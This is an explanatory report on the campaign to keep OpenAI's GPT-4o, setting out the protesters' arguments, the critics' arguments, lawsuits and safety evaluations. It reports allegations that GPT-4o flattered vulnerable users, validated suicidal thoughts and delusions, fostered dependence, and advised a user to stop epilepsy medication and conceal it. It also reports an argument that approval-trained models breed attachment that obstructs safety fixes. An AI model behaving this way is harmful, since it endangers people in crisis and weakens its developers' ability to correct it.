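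Users complained on Reddit and X. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* called them a small but vocal group. OpenAI had reversed an earlier plan to drop Standard voice in September 2025, but this time it said virtually everyone who used voice had already moved to GPT-Live. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI to Retire Advanced and Standard Voice Options by December 11* reported that the company would use what it had learned from users of the older modes to improve the new one, including the depth of its answers and its continuity between conversations. OpenAI had similarly told GPT-4o's users that they would lose that model but its successor would take on the qualities they liked.

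### Which protests won a reversal

Setting the clearest cases side by side suggests what the successful protests had in common.

| Change | Notice | Was the old version still widely used? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play, 2023 | None | Yes | Restored after seven weeks for older accounts |
| Soulmate, 2023 | About a week | Yes, by its remaining users | Closed |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | Yes, it was the default | Restored within days for paying users |
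| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | No, 0.1% of users a day by OpenAI's count | Retired |
| ChatGPT's older voice modes, 2026 | 31 days | No, by OpenAI's account | Retirement set for 11 December |

The evidence is only a handful of cases, but it suggests that companies gave way when a change reached many paying customers at once and they could still run the old version. Soulmate was shutting down, so its users had no leverage, and by 2026 only a small group still defended GPT-4o and the older voice modes. Usage figures are a biased measure of demand, because a company's choice of default influences which version people use. A company can reduce the number of people who will object to losing an old version by making the new one the default and waiting before it withdraws the old one.

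Luka reversed a change that it had made for safety reasons. It removed erotic role-play after a regulator's order, then restored it within weeks, though not for new accounts. Changes prompted by outside claims over content may be harder to reverse. Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, deleted a number of copyrighted ones and said they would not return, according to a news report that Do and colleagues cite.

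In the protesters' two best-documented victories, Luka restored the old Replika for existing customers and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying ones, but neither company made the old behaviour the default for new users again.

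## The case for keeping the warmer model

Campaigners for GPT-4o make three independent arguments. The first is that the model gave people real support, so removing it harmed them. The second is that adults who pay for a service should be able to choose what they talk to. The third is that a company that encourages people to form a relationship with its product owes them notice and continuity when it ends that relationship. Someone who thinks GPT-4o mostly flattered its users could reject the first argument and still accept the other two.

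### The support users say they lost

Many of the protesters' posts from August 2025 describe GPT-4o as a steady presence that did not judge them. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a study of posts on X, wrote that it had "saved me from anxiety and depression". In the petition *Open Source GPT-4o*, Damore (2025) calls the model assistive technology for neurodivergent people, veterans, insomniacs and the bereaved. Damore writes that it matched a user's tone, helped people slow their breathing during a panic and remembered things when they could not. The petition describes withdrawing it without an equivalent as discrimination and urges users to file complaints under the Americans with Disabilities Act.

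The *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) uses the phrase "cognitive prosthetic" and says that community members use the model to deal with other people better, not to replace them. For example, an autistic employee might paste in an ambiguous email from a manager, ask what it probably means and get help with a reply. Warmth helps here because a person who feels judged for asking may stop.

The campaign supports this argument with its own survey. #Keep4o Community (2026), a case file sent to OpenAI that May, reports answers from 645 people. Three quarters said their relationships with other people had improved while they had stable access to GPT-4o. Among users with disabilities, 65% called it a significant or critical aid. Of the users with health conditions or disabilities who had looked for an alternative, 95% said no other model could replace it. The February press release, which counted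 604 respondents in what appears to be the same survey, says that 1% reported worse social lives. It also says that 47% of those who used the model for accessibility said their therapists approved, and none said their therapists disapproved.

These figures come from committed users who were afraid of losing the model, and the people it had helped most had the strongest reason to answer. Respondents rated their earlier lives from memory and reported their therapists' opinions second-hand. The press release nonetheless compares the improvement to the effect of antidepressants. Drug trials test the drug against a placebo in similar groups of patients. This survey had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of GPT-4o from recovery that would have happened anyway. The same problem affects the campaign's archive of more than 1,300 testimonies. One caregiver credits two weeks with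 GPT-4o for ending five years of irritable bowel syndrome, a condition whose symptoms often come and go on their own.

Independent evidence on companion chatbots is more careful, but the studies are small. Wu cites two studies of Replika users by Skjuve and colleagues. The first, published in 2021, interviewed 18 users and found that a relationship with the chatbot could be rewarding and could improve their sense of wellbeing, particularly when they felt that it accepted and understood them. The second followed 25 users for 12 weeks and found that relationships generally formed gradually and that people differed widely in how much they confided. The studies make it plausible that a chatbot can comfort lonely people. But they cannot show how much loneliness falls, because they had so few participants, or whether it falls for people who would not seek out a companion app, because all the participants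 had chosen one.

The findings carry over to GPT-4o only in part. Users of both products praise having a listener who does not judge. Wu also cites a 2017 experiment in which people were more satisfied with a film-recommending chatbot when they and the chatbot exchanged personal disclosures, so the relationship can matter even when a chatbot is not a companion. But satisfaction is a weaker result than wellbeing. Replika's users had also signed up for a companion, while most people came to ChatGPT for other reasons. And a model that agrees too readily may feel accepting only because it agrees.

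It is hard to infer benefit from strong preference, mainly because people may love a model for helping them or for praising them, and both groups would sign the same petition. There is better evidence that removing a model harms users. Do and colleagues measured rises in anxious and suicidal language on forums after companies changed or closed companion chatbots. This doesn't show that the chatbots were good for their users, since people can also suffer when they lose something that wasn't helping them.

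Campaigners reply that many testimonies describe results outside the chat, such as a doctorate defended with distinction or a musician writing again after an injury. Wu adds that users know how a model affects their own lives, which companies' benchmarks rarely measure. Some people very probably benefited, but the testimonies cannot show how many, or whether a warm model that corrected them more often would have helped them just as much.

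### The right of paying adults to choose

One protester wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and called it a basic right. Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who pulls away a child's plate and claims to know better. A subscriber said in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't* that they paid for Plus only because of GPT-4o.

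The modest version of this argument is that customers who select GPT-4o should get answers from GPT-4o, or at least be told when another model is answering. This is hard to dispute, and it holds whether or not the model is good for anyone. The more ambitious version is that OpenAI should keep offering the model as long as people will pay for it. This needs further support, because companies withdraw products all the time. Campaigners point out that they are asking for no new work, only for OpenAI to keep a finished model available.

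Psychological reactance, a theory the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966, helps explain the anger. When people lose a freedom they believed they had, they try to recover it by resisting, finding workarounds or recruiting others, and the lost option often becomes more attractive to them. An openly imposed restriction provokes more resistance than the same limit introduced quietly, and a change people can opt into provokes less. In August 2025, subscribers went from a menu of models to a single family within a day, and they knew who had made the decision.

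Lai tested part of this idea by grading 1,482 posts on how strongly they described a loss of choice, then checking which ones also made claims about rights or consent. About 15% of posts with mild or no language about lost choice made such claims, compared with 52% of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed". Language about grief and friendship did not rise in the same way. The pattern fits reactance, but 31 posts is a small sample, and a person angry enough to write "forced" may also be more likely to write "rights".

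The press release claims, based on Lai's result, that users whose choice is violated are twice as likely to join the protest. Her data cannot support that, because everyone in her sample was already posting under the hashtag.

Reactance partly supports the protesters' case, since it suggests that OpenAI would have met less anger if it had let people move to GPT-5 when they were ready. But it also makes the size of the August outcry a poor measure of GPT-4o's value, because some of the anger came from being overruled.

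Campaigners also dispute OpenAI's statement that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Clubic pointed out that 0.1% of 800 million users is 800,000 people. Free users could not select the model, so counting them makes the share look smaller. If one user in twenty paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had a choice. The petition *Save GPT-4o* adds that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and they had to switch back by hand. Both objections are reasonable, and demand was probably higher than 0.1%, though it would still have come from a small minority of subscribers.

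### Notice, continuity and the cost of leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Their loyalty affects which they choose. A company learns of its mistakes from lost sales when leaving is easy, but more people stay and protest when leaving is hard.

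Leaving ChatGPT was hard for unusual reasons. Subscribers had spent months learning which prompts worked and building routines around the answers. Some had also formed a relationship with a named character they believed only GPT-4o could produce. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Lai calls this "platform-bound companionship" and uses it to explain why few of the posts she read were about moving to another service. Soulmate's users, by contrast, often tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere.

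The pattern had exceptions. One person in the forum thread claimed to have moved an AI companion to another platform after the GPT-5 launch, and Damore's petition promised guides for approximating GPT-4o with smaller open models. The movement also used the threat of leaving to put pressure on OpenAI, giving it until 12 February 2026 to meet their demands and calling for mass cancellations the next day, but OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule.

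Campaigners argue that OpenAI helped create users' attachment to the model, so it should bear some of the burden of ending it. At the launch in May 2024, the model laughed at jokes and could be interrupted like a person, and Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. Campaigners object that the company later described such bonds as a danger. Lai similarly argues, in calmer language, that companies which cultivate companion-like characters should plan for how those relationships end, by offering archives, optional access to the old model, or ways to carry part of the relationship over to a new one.

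The movement's most specific evidence is what Altman said in public. According to the press release, he told viewers of a livestream on 29 October 2025 that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o", and answered "Yes" when someone asked whether adults would get the older models back without rerouting. OpenAI announced the retirement three months later. Together with his August pledge of "plenty of notice", the "no plans" statement gave people who renewed their subscriptions good reason to expect more than 15 days' warning, although it was not a promise to keep the model. The press release also alleges that OpenAI had already decided on the retirement and hid it to protect its holiday revenue. The only evidence it offers for this is the order of events, which is equally consistent with a change of mind.

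Some campaigners have tried to turn the argument into a legal claim. #keep4o's *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026) provides email templates in three languages for complaints under the European Union's 2019 directive on digital content and services. If a company changes a digital service in a way that disadvantages the consumer more than slightly, the directive generally lets the consumer end the contract free of charge, unless the company offers the unchanged version at no extra cost. The directive therefore protects what Hirschman calls exit, and it gives companies a reason to keep an old version available but does not require them to.

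Wu notes that large organisations can use contracts and technical staff to limit the damage when a model changes, while a single subscriber cannot. Notice is the easiest part of the campaign's case to accept, since it places little burden on a company and does not require it to keep a model running indefinitely.

### The demands and what came of them

The campaign's demands varied over time. The table sets out the main ones and how OpenAI had responded by mid-October 2026.

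| Demand | Result |
|---|---|
| Permanent access to GPT-4o as a legacy model | Granted to paying users in August 2025, without a promise of permanence, and ended in February 2026 |
| Longer notice before a retirement | Not met for GPT-4o (15 days); later retirements of GPT-4.5 and o3 came with 30 and 90 days |
| No silent routing to other models | Not met; OpenAI explained the practice and continued it |
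| A dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o | Not met |
| Release of the weights | Not met; no reply to the requests |
| A signed public apology | Not met by May, when the campaign said it had received no response at all |

量子位 counts the model's return in August 2025 as the movement's only victory. The longer notice for other models may be a second, smaller one, although OpenAI has not linked it to the protest.

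The request for a dated snapshot, a fixed copy of the model for developers, is technical but modest. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring the improvements in ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o to a dated model. If it had, people who missed that version could have used it through other software after February 2026, until OpenAI shut down the snapshot too.

### Who would pay to keep the model running

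In its May case file, the movement proposed a "Legacy Tier" that Plus and Pro subscribers could pay extra for. Each subscriber would get a daily allowance, for example 50,000 tokens on a basic plan or 200,000 on a premium one, with a counter showing how much was left. OpenAI would freeze the model, so the company would pay only to run it.

The proposal deals well with heavy users, because the allowance caps what each can cost. It says less about fixed costs. A company has to keep machines ready for a model even when few people are using it, and staff have to maintain it and handle safety problems. Put simply, the fee that breaks even is:

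monthly fee = cost of the tokens used + (fixed monthly cost ÷ number of subscribers)

Suppose the fixed cost is $1 million a month and tokens cost $5 per million (both figures are invented). A subscriber who used the whole basic allowance would consume 1.5 million tokens a month, which would cost $7.50. If 800,000 people joined, each would need to pay about $9 a month. If only 23,930 joined, the number who had signed the main petition by October, the fee would be about $49. Whether the tier is affordable therefore depends on whether the campaign is right about how many people want GPT-4o. OpenAI could have tested this by taking advance orders.

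Anthropic set a precedent when it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but let paying users keep using it, 量子位 reports. According to the case file, Anthropic also postponed retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5 because users asked it to. These decisions show that a company can afford to keep some older models available, but not necessarily all of them. In May, campaigners could also point out that OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for developers. They will lose that argument in January 2027, when OpenAI shuts down the last text versions in its API.

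### Whether open weights would remove the safeguards

BlueBeba's October 2026 plan for "archival open weights" is attractive because other people would run the published model, so its developer would not have to pay to keep it running. The plan would also answer the complaint about continuity more fully than a paid tier, since no company could end access again. BlueBeba wanted the model because of how it responds to people. Two days earlier he had used it for a live video conversation, and he wrote that understanding people in real time was worth more than benchmark scores.

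OpenAI does not oppose open weights in general. Altman once said, in a remark Willison recorded, that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on the question, and it published open-weight models on 5 August 2025, two days before it removed GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* argues that such models let governments and institutions keep sensitive data under local control. Damore's petition adds that Elon Musk's xAI released the weights of two older Grok models, and concludes that OpenAI is holding back only to keep control.

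The main objection to releasing GPT-4o's weights is that a release is permanent. When OpenAI was preparing its open-weight model in July 2025, its research leader Aidan Clark wrote, "This one can't be deprecated", as The Decoder reported. Clark meant this as a reason for caution, but permanence is what GPT-4o's admirers want. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a policy submission from a European think tank, says that people can easily strip the safety training from released models, and that thousands of such versions are already in circulation. OpenAI's router and monitoring would also not cover copies of GPT-4o that other people ran, and OpenAI could not correct a fault in those copies the way it corrected one in April 2025.

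Campaigners have a good answer to worries about crime or weapons, which is that openly releasing a model from 2024 would add little to what attackers can already download. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached the level of leading American models in July. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in the same debate that open release makes AI "ungovernable", but that he might accept the added risk from a model as strong as Kimi K3.

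That answer does not address the danger particular to GPT-4o, which arises in long conversations with vulnerable people. The campaign and its critics disagree about the guardrails meant to reduce that danger. In the community survey, 81% of accessibility users said the guardrails had made them feel shamed or disempowered. A copy without a router would be an improvement for them, but it would not interrupt a user who was losing touch with reality. Apache 2.0, the licence the July coalition requested, would also let any business build a companion app on GPT-4o and market it to lonely people. The non-commercial research licence in the February petition would forbid that, at least on paper.

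A release would also directly help fewer people than the petitions suggest. Damore estimates that GPT-4o has 200 to 500 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Even compressed to one byte each, they would fill 200 to 500 gigabytes of memory, while a high-end gaming graphics card has around 24. Most people would therefore depend on someone else to host the model, though they could choose among hosts and move if one closed.

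The July coalition's fallback request was for a public commitment not to delete the weights. This would avoid nearly all of these problems. It would not give anyone access to GPT-4o now, but it would keep a later release or a paid tier possible. Storing a model costs little compared with running it, and Anthropic has already made such a commitment for its own models.

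## The case for removing the warmer model

Critics of GPT-4o see many users' love for it as part of the problem. Most users lose little when a chatbot overpraises a poem. But someone who is becoming delusional, suicidal or isolated needs a listener who will sometimes disagree, even though they may most value a chatbot that always agrees with them.

Suppose a man comes to believe that his neighbours are sending him messages through the street lights. His sister tells him to see a doctor. A chatbot trained to please tells him that it makes sense to feel watched, and asks what the messages say. He will probably trust the chatbot more than his sister. If the company replaces it with one that also suggests a doctor, he will probably protest because of the same fault the company was trying to fix.

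The critics' argument holds even if most protesters don't resemble this invented man, as long as a company can't use the strength of users' objections to tell those it helped from those it harmed. If so, a passionate protest is a reason to examine the model more closely before bringing it back.

Altman made part of this argument while he was bringing GPT-4o back. On 10 August 2025, two days after promising its return, he posted about people's attachment to particular models. According to Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*, he wrote that OpenAI did not want its AI to reinforce a mentally fragile user's delusions. He added that most people could tell reality from role-play, but "a small percentage cannot". The writer Jasmine Sun, whom Tangermann also quotes, blamed the incentives, saying that "humans want self-destructive things" and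 that companies like OpenAI profit from supplying them.

The bluntest criticism came in November 2025, when the OpenAI employee "roon" posted that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned". Wu confirmed roon's job from the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 document that required them to prove where they worked. The post is good evidence of what one insider thought, but it gave no reasons.

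### What the lawsuits allege

The most serious evidence comes from lawsuits, which contain allegations rather than findings. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), says that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company as saying that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse" or "unauthorized use" of the product.

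Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. If they can prove this, OpenAI knew from the start that the quality campaigners defend was a defect. The plaintiffs also claim that ChatGPT caused delusions or suicide in people with no earlier mental health problems. If so, screening out people with a diagnosis would not be enough to protect users.

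Press reports around GPT-4o's retirement usually cited eight lawsuits, but more had been filed by then. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death cases and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the questions the cases share, such as how OpenAI designed and tested the model. It is not a ruling on whether the claims are true. Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases share the claim that GPT-4o is a defective product.

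The number of suits has nearly tripled since. In July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated cases before him (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

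Some of the 33 may not involve GPT-4o. The family in that headline is suing over conversations their 15-year-old son had with ChatGPT in March and April 2026, weeks after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the service. They allege that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. If they are right, retiring GPT-4o did not end the danger, and critics who blame only that model are blaming the wrong model or too few models.

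In a more recent case that does name GPT-4o, Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026, alleging that the model advised her to cut down and then stop her epilepsy medication, and to hide this from her doctors. She died on 12 February, the day before OpenAI retired the model. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the case involved an older version and that newer ones better recognise urgent situations. If any of her conversations about the medication took place after 7 August 2025, they were possible only because OpenAI had reversed its first removal of the model.

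State governments have made similar accusations. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent.

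Much of the litigation may depend on whether ChatGPT is legally a product, a question that has little to do with warmth. American product liability law can hold a maker responsible for a defective product without proof that it was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so those stricter rules would not apply. It made a related argument in October, telling a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT could not count as a product in suits over a mass shooting, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The families reply that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design choice. A court could therefore rule for OpenAI without deciding whether GPT-4o harmed anyone.

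A plaintiff can win an early ruling that settles none of the facts. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI had objected to the family suing in two courts. The judge rejected that objection and did not rule on what the chatbot had done.

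These cases can't show how often such harm happens, because lawyers bring the worst ones and ordinary conversations don't lead to lawsuits. Chat records can show what the model wrote, but not whether the person would have lived without the conversation. If the records support the families' accounts, GPT-4o sometimes encouraged people in crisis, which would be a reason to change or withdraw it even if no court ever found that it caused a death.

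### How many users may be at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimates the share of weekly users who show signs of three problems. Platformer converted the shares into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's total of more than 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate people a week |
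|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI's examples of emotional reliance involve someone who seems exclusively attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Its suicide figure for messages includes less explicit signs that its figure for users leaves out.

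Adding the rows would overcount, because one person can appear in several of them. OpenAI also warns that its system produces false alarms, which matter a lot when the signs it is meant to detect are rare. In an invented example, 500 of a million users show signs of psychosis. A detector that catches 80% of them flags 400 people and misses 100. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, that adds about 300 people. The company would then report 700 people, or 0.07% of users, and more than two in five of them would be false alarms.

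Defenders of GPT-4o can fairly point out that about 99.85% of users showed no sign of unusual attachment in a given week. Critics can answer that a product used by hundreds of millions of people can harm very many of them even if it harms only a tiny share, and that the people who stayed with GPT-4o were not typical users. By October 2025 it was available only to paying users who selected it, and people deeply attached to the model had more reason to pay for it and select it. OpenAI did not break down its estimates by model, so they don't show how common attachment was among those who kept using GPT-4o.

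The figures are even weaker evidence about cause, because GPT-5 had been the default for more than two months and some people in crisis would have turned to any chatbot. They do support Altman's claim that a small percentage of users are vulnerable, and the conclusion that this small percentage is a large number of people.

### Whether the replacement was safer

Removing a model protects people only if they move to something better. In August 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. In October it updated GPT-5 and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the new version with GPT-4o on more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. They found that the new version gave 39% fewer undesired responses on serious mental health symptoms, 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance.

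This is the most direct evidence that withdrawing GPT-4o made vulnerable people safer, though it comes from OpenAI, which wanted to withdraw the model. OpenAI chose the conversations because models tended to fail on them, so the percentages do not describe ordinary chats. The experts agreed on 71% to 77% of ratings, which OpenAI calls fair.

The October tests also weaken the case for the first removal. On OpenAI's automated test of emotional reliance, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the August version. On difficult mental health conversations, the scores were 92% and 27%. So in August OpenAI had abruptly moved everyone to a model that still failed about half or more of the hard cases in these tests. By February 2026 it had a much stronger safety argument but did not make it publicly.

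Keeman and Keeman (2026), who are outside OpenAI, got more mixed results in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, with situations such as a panic attack or a teenager looking for an AI friend, and ran each one five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Another language model scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on a set of clinical criteria.

GPT-5-mini was better at detecting a crisis, scoring 9.20 on average to GPT-4o's 8.41. The difference was largest in a conversation with a minor who disclosed self-harm, where GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early turns and GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-4o gave safer advice, scoring 9.70 to GPT-5-mini's 9.28, because it more often left questions to professionals. Its lead on advice was two points in the panic attack conversation. The models' empathy scores hardly differed.

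This test supports a narrower version of the critics' claim. GPT-4o was more likely to miss that someone was in danger, but it was not worse in every respect. The user's lines were scripted and did not respond to the chatbot, so the test could not show dependence building over months. Keeman and Keeman also scored the replies with their own company's software, and the GPT-4o they tested through the API may have differed from the one in ChatGPT.

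### The OpenAI and MIT trial

A randomised trial can partly separate a chatbot's effects on people from differences in who chooses to use it, which surveys and chat records cannot do. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which varied how participants communicated with the chatbot (by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice) and what they talked about (personal matters, impersonal tasks or whatever they liked). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

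The assigned conditions had small and mixed effects. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less dependent. Voice users seemed less lonely and less dependent at first than people who typed, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Most consistently, people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whatever their condition.

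Critics often cite that last result, but it does not come from a randomised comparison. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy use may have isolated them, or isolated people may have used it more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of GPT-4o did harm or good overall. It also had no less flattering model for comparison. The closest test of warmth was the expressive voice, which did not make people more dependent than text did at ordinary levels of use.

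This is the best evidence GPT-4o's defenders have that an ordinary person could use the model for a month without much effect. It is weaker evidence about the people in the lawsuits, because their alleged decline took months and would be too rare to appear reliably among 981 participants. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07% a week, a group that size would contain, on average, fewer than one person with signs of psychosis or mania.

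### Why a loved model is hard to withdraw

Some critics worry less about GPT-4o itself than about how its defenders limited OpenAI's freedom to act. Customers want a bank to fix the faults in its app, but when a chatbot's fault is flattery, many users experience it as the best feature and fight to keep it. Training on users' approval favours whatever makes people like a model, and people defend what they like, so this can happen even if the model has no wish to survive.

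*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. A company can easily change a model while few people are attached to it. As more users become attached, they experience each change as the loss of a companion and protest together, which makes even safety fixes difficult. The company may then keep an older model running despite its known faults to avoid the backlash. Naito describes this as a closing window for intervention and argues that companies and regulators should act before it closes. Keeman and Keeman mention another researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal, which makes attachment a safety concern.

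Naito collected 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, most of them from X. He found expressions of attachment in 58 of 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of 76 English ones (38%). The English posts more often contained complaints about OpenAI, jokes or insults. He suggests that the window for changing a model may therefore close at different times in different countries, though he thinks it would be unrealistic for a company to keep a separate version for each country.

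The study shows that many people who posted were attached to GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that attached users resisted more than others or that their resistance changed what a company could do. Naito searched for posts about GPT-4o, so he was likely to find the people who cared most. Later events support him only in part. Protest reversed the first removal, and even the September rerouting set off a new petition, but OpenAI still retired GPT-4o on schedule. On that evidence, attachment delayed the withdrawal by about six months.

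If the critics are right about the risks, the delay exposed users to them for longer. It also gave OpenAI time to improve GPT-5, which probably made the second removal safer than the first.

Campaigners have a strong reply to the whole argument. If passionate protest counts as a sign of unhealthy attachment, users have no way to defend a model that really did help them, because the more it helped, the more suspicious their defence would look. People also protest when a library closes, so strong feeling alone cannot decide the question. Critics need independent evidence of harm, such as clinical tests or chat records. They have some for people in crisis, but very little for the much larger number of users who simply preferred GPT-4o.

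### Harm from the withdrawal itself

Removing a model can hurt people even when the removal is justified, and the users most at risk from the model may also be the ones most hurt by losing it. Do and colleagues' study of companion-chatbot forums and De Freitas and colleagues' experiments on imagined updates both suggest this, but neither team followed GPT-4o users clinically before and after they lost the model.

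In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the psychologist Stephanie Johnson said that healthy people might be fine, but some of the most attached users could grieve as they would for a friend. "They're losing their support system," she said. Her view fits posts in Naito's sample, including one from a Japanese user who had cried all morning, though neither source shows how many people felt this way or for how long.

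Retiring a model can also move users to less safe versions of it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users were building their own versions of GPT-4o through the API before the retirement. Those versions would lack ChatGPT's router. The users who built them were presumably among the most attached, so the retirement may have removed a safeguard from some of the people whose attachment was most worrying.

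Naito, who thinks attachment obstructs safety work, recommends much of what the campaigners asked for: a clear schedule, gradual change and a short period in which both models are available. He wants companies to measure attachment as it forms, using signs such as sustained daily use instead of reading conversations. Gradual withdrawal is easier on users who would grieve, but it prolongs the exposure of users whom the model is harming. How long the overlap should last depends on how many users are in each group, and neither OpenAI's weekly estimates nor the forum studies provide those numbers for GPT-4o.

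## The case for letting users set the tone

Campaigners and critics treat warmth as part of GPT-4o, to be kept or removed with the model. OpenAI came to treat warmth as adjustable. Since August 2025, its position has been to keep the newer model, make it friendlier, and let each user change the tone within limits the company sets.

The argument is that users want different things from a chatbot. Some want it to talk like a friend, others want it to give the answer and stop, and no default can suit both. OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑5.1* (2025), its announcement of the first major update to GPT-5, that preferences vary "from person to person and even from conversation to conversation". If tone is a setting, each group can have the style it prefers. OpenAI can put its latest safety training into one current model and let people choose how chatty it is, but not how accurate it is.

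Letting users set the tone would give campaigners a warm chatbot and critics a safer one. It works only if a company can change a chatbot's tone without changing the content of its answers, and only if tone is what GPT-4o's admirers missed.

### OpenAI's changes of tone, August 2025 to October 2026

The first tone settings came out before the protest but did not prevent it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-5 launched on 7 August 2025 with a default style, described as "clear, neutral, and adaptable", and four alternatives called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Subscribers could therefore choose Listener, the warm style, on the day they lost GPT-4o, though only in text, because the settings did not apply to voice conversations.

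On 15 August OpenAI changed GPT-5's default tone after users said the model seemed "too reserved and professional". It added small acknowledgements such as "Good question" and "Great start", and brief recognition of the user's circumstances where relevant. OpenAI said the difference should feel subtle. Altman told reporters, "I like the new one much better", according to a CNBC report relayed by Asianet Newsable. He also said users would soon be able to adjust the style themselves, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reported.

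GPT-5.1 followed on 12 November. OpenAI called the Instant version "warmer by default" and published sample answers beside GPT-5's. In one, a user asks for tips on relaxing, and GPT-5 goes straight to a list. GPT-5.1 Instant first addresses the user as Ron and tells him that his stress is normal with everything he has going on. It then recommends much the same things, including slow breathing, music, a few minutes outdoors and a warm shower, so in this example the tone changed much more than the advice.

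In the same release, the style presets Listener and Robot became Friendly and Efficient. OpenAI also added Professional, Candid and Quirky, and left Cynical and Nerdy unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) linked the update to users' attachment to ChatGPT's personality and their protests when it changed. On 19 December OpenAI added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, so a user could choose more warmth and fewer emojis.

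The table tracks the default tone of OpenAI's everyday models, using the company's release notes and announcements. The last column is an interpretation of OpenAI's wording, since the notes describe tone but don't measure it.

| Date | Model | What OpenAI said it changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Added short acknowledgements | Warmer |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Made the default warmer and more conversational | Warmer |
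| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Kept GPT-5.1's warmer tone | Unchanged |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Made it more conversational and better at suiting its tone to the context | Slightly warmer |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Made it "more measured and grounded" | Cooler |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Cut needless caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrases | Less preachy |
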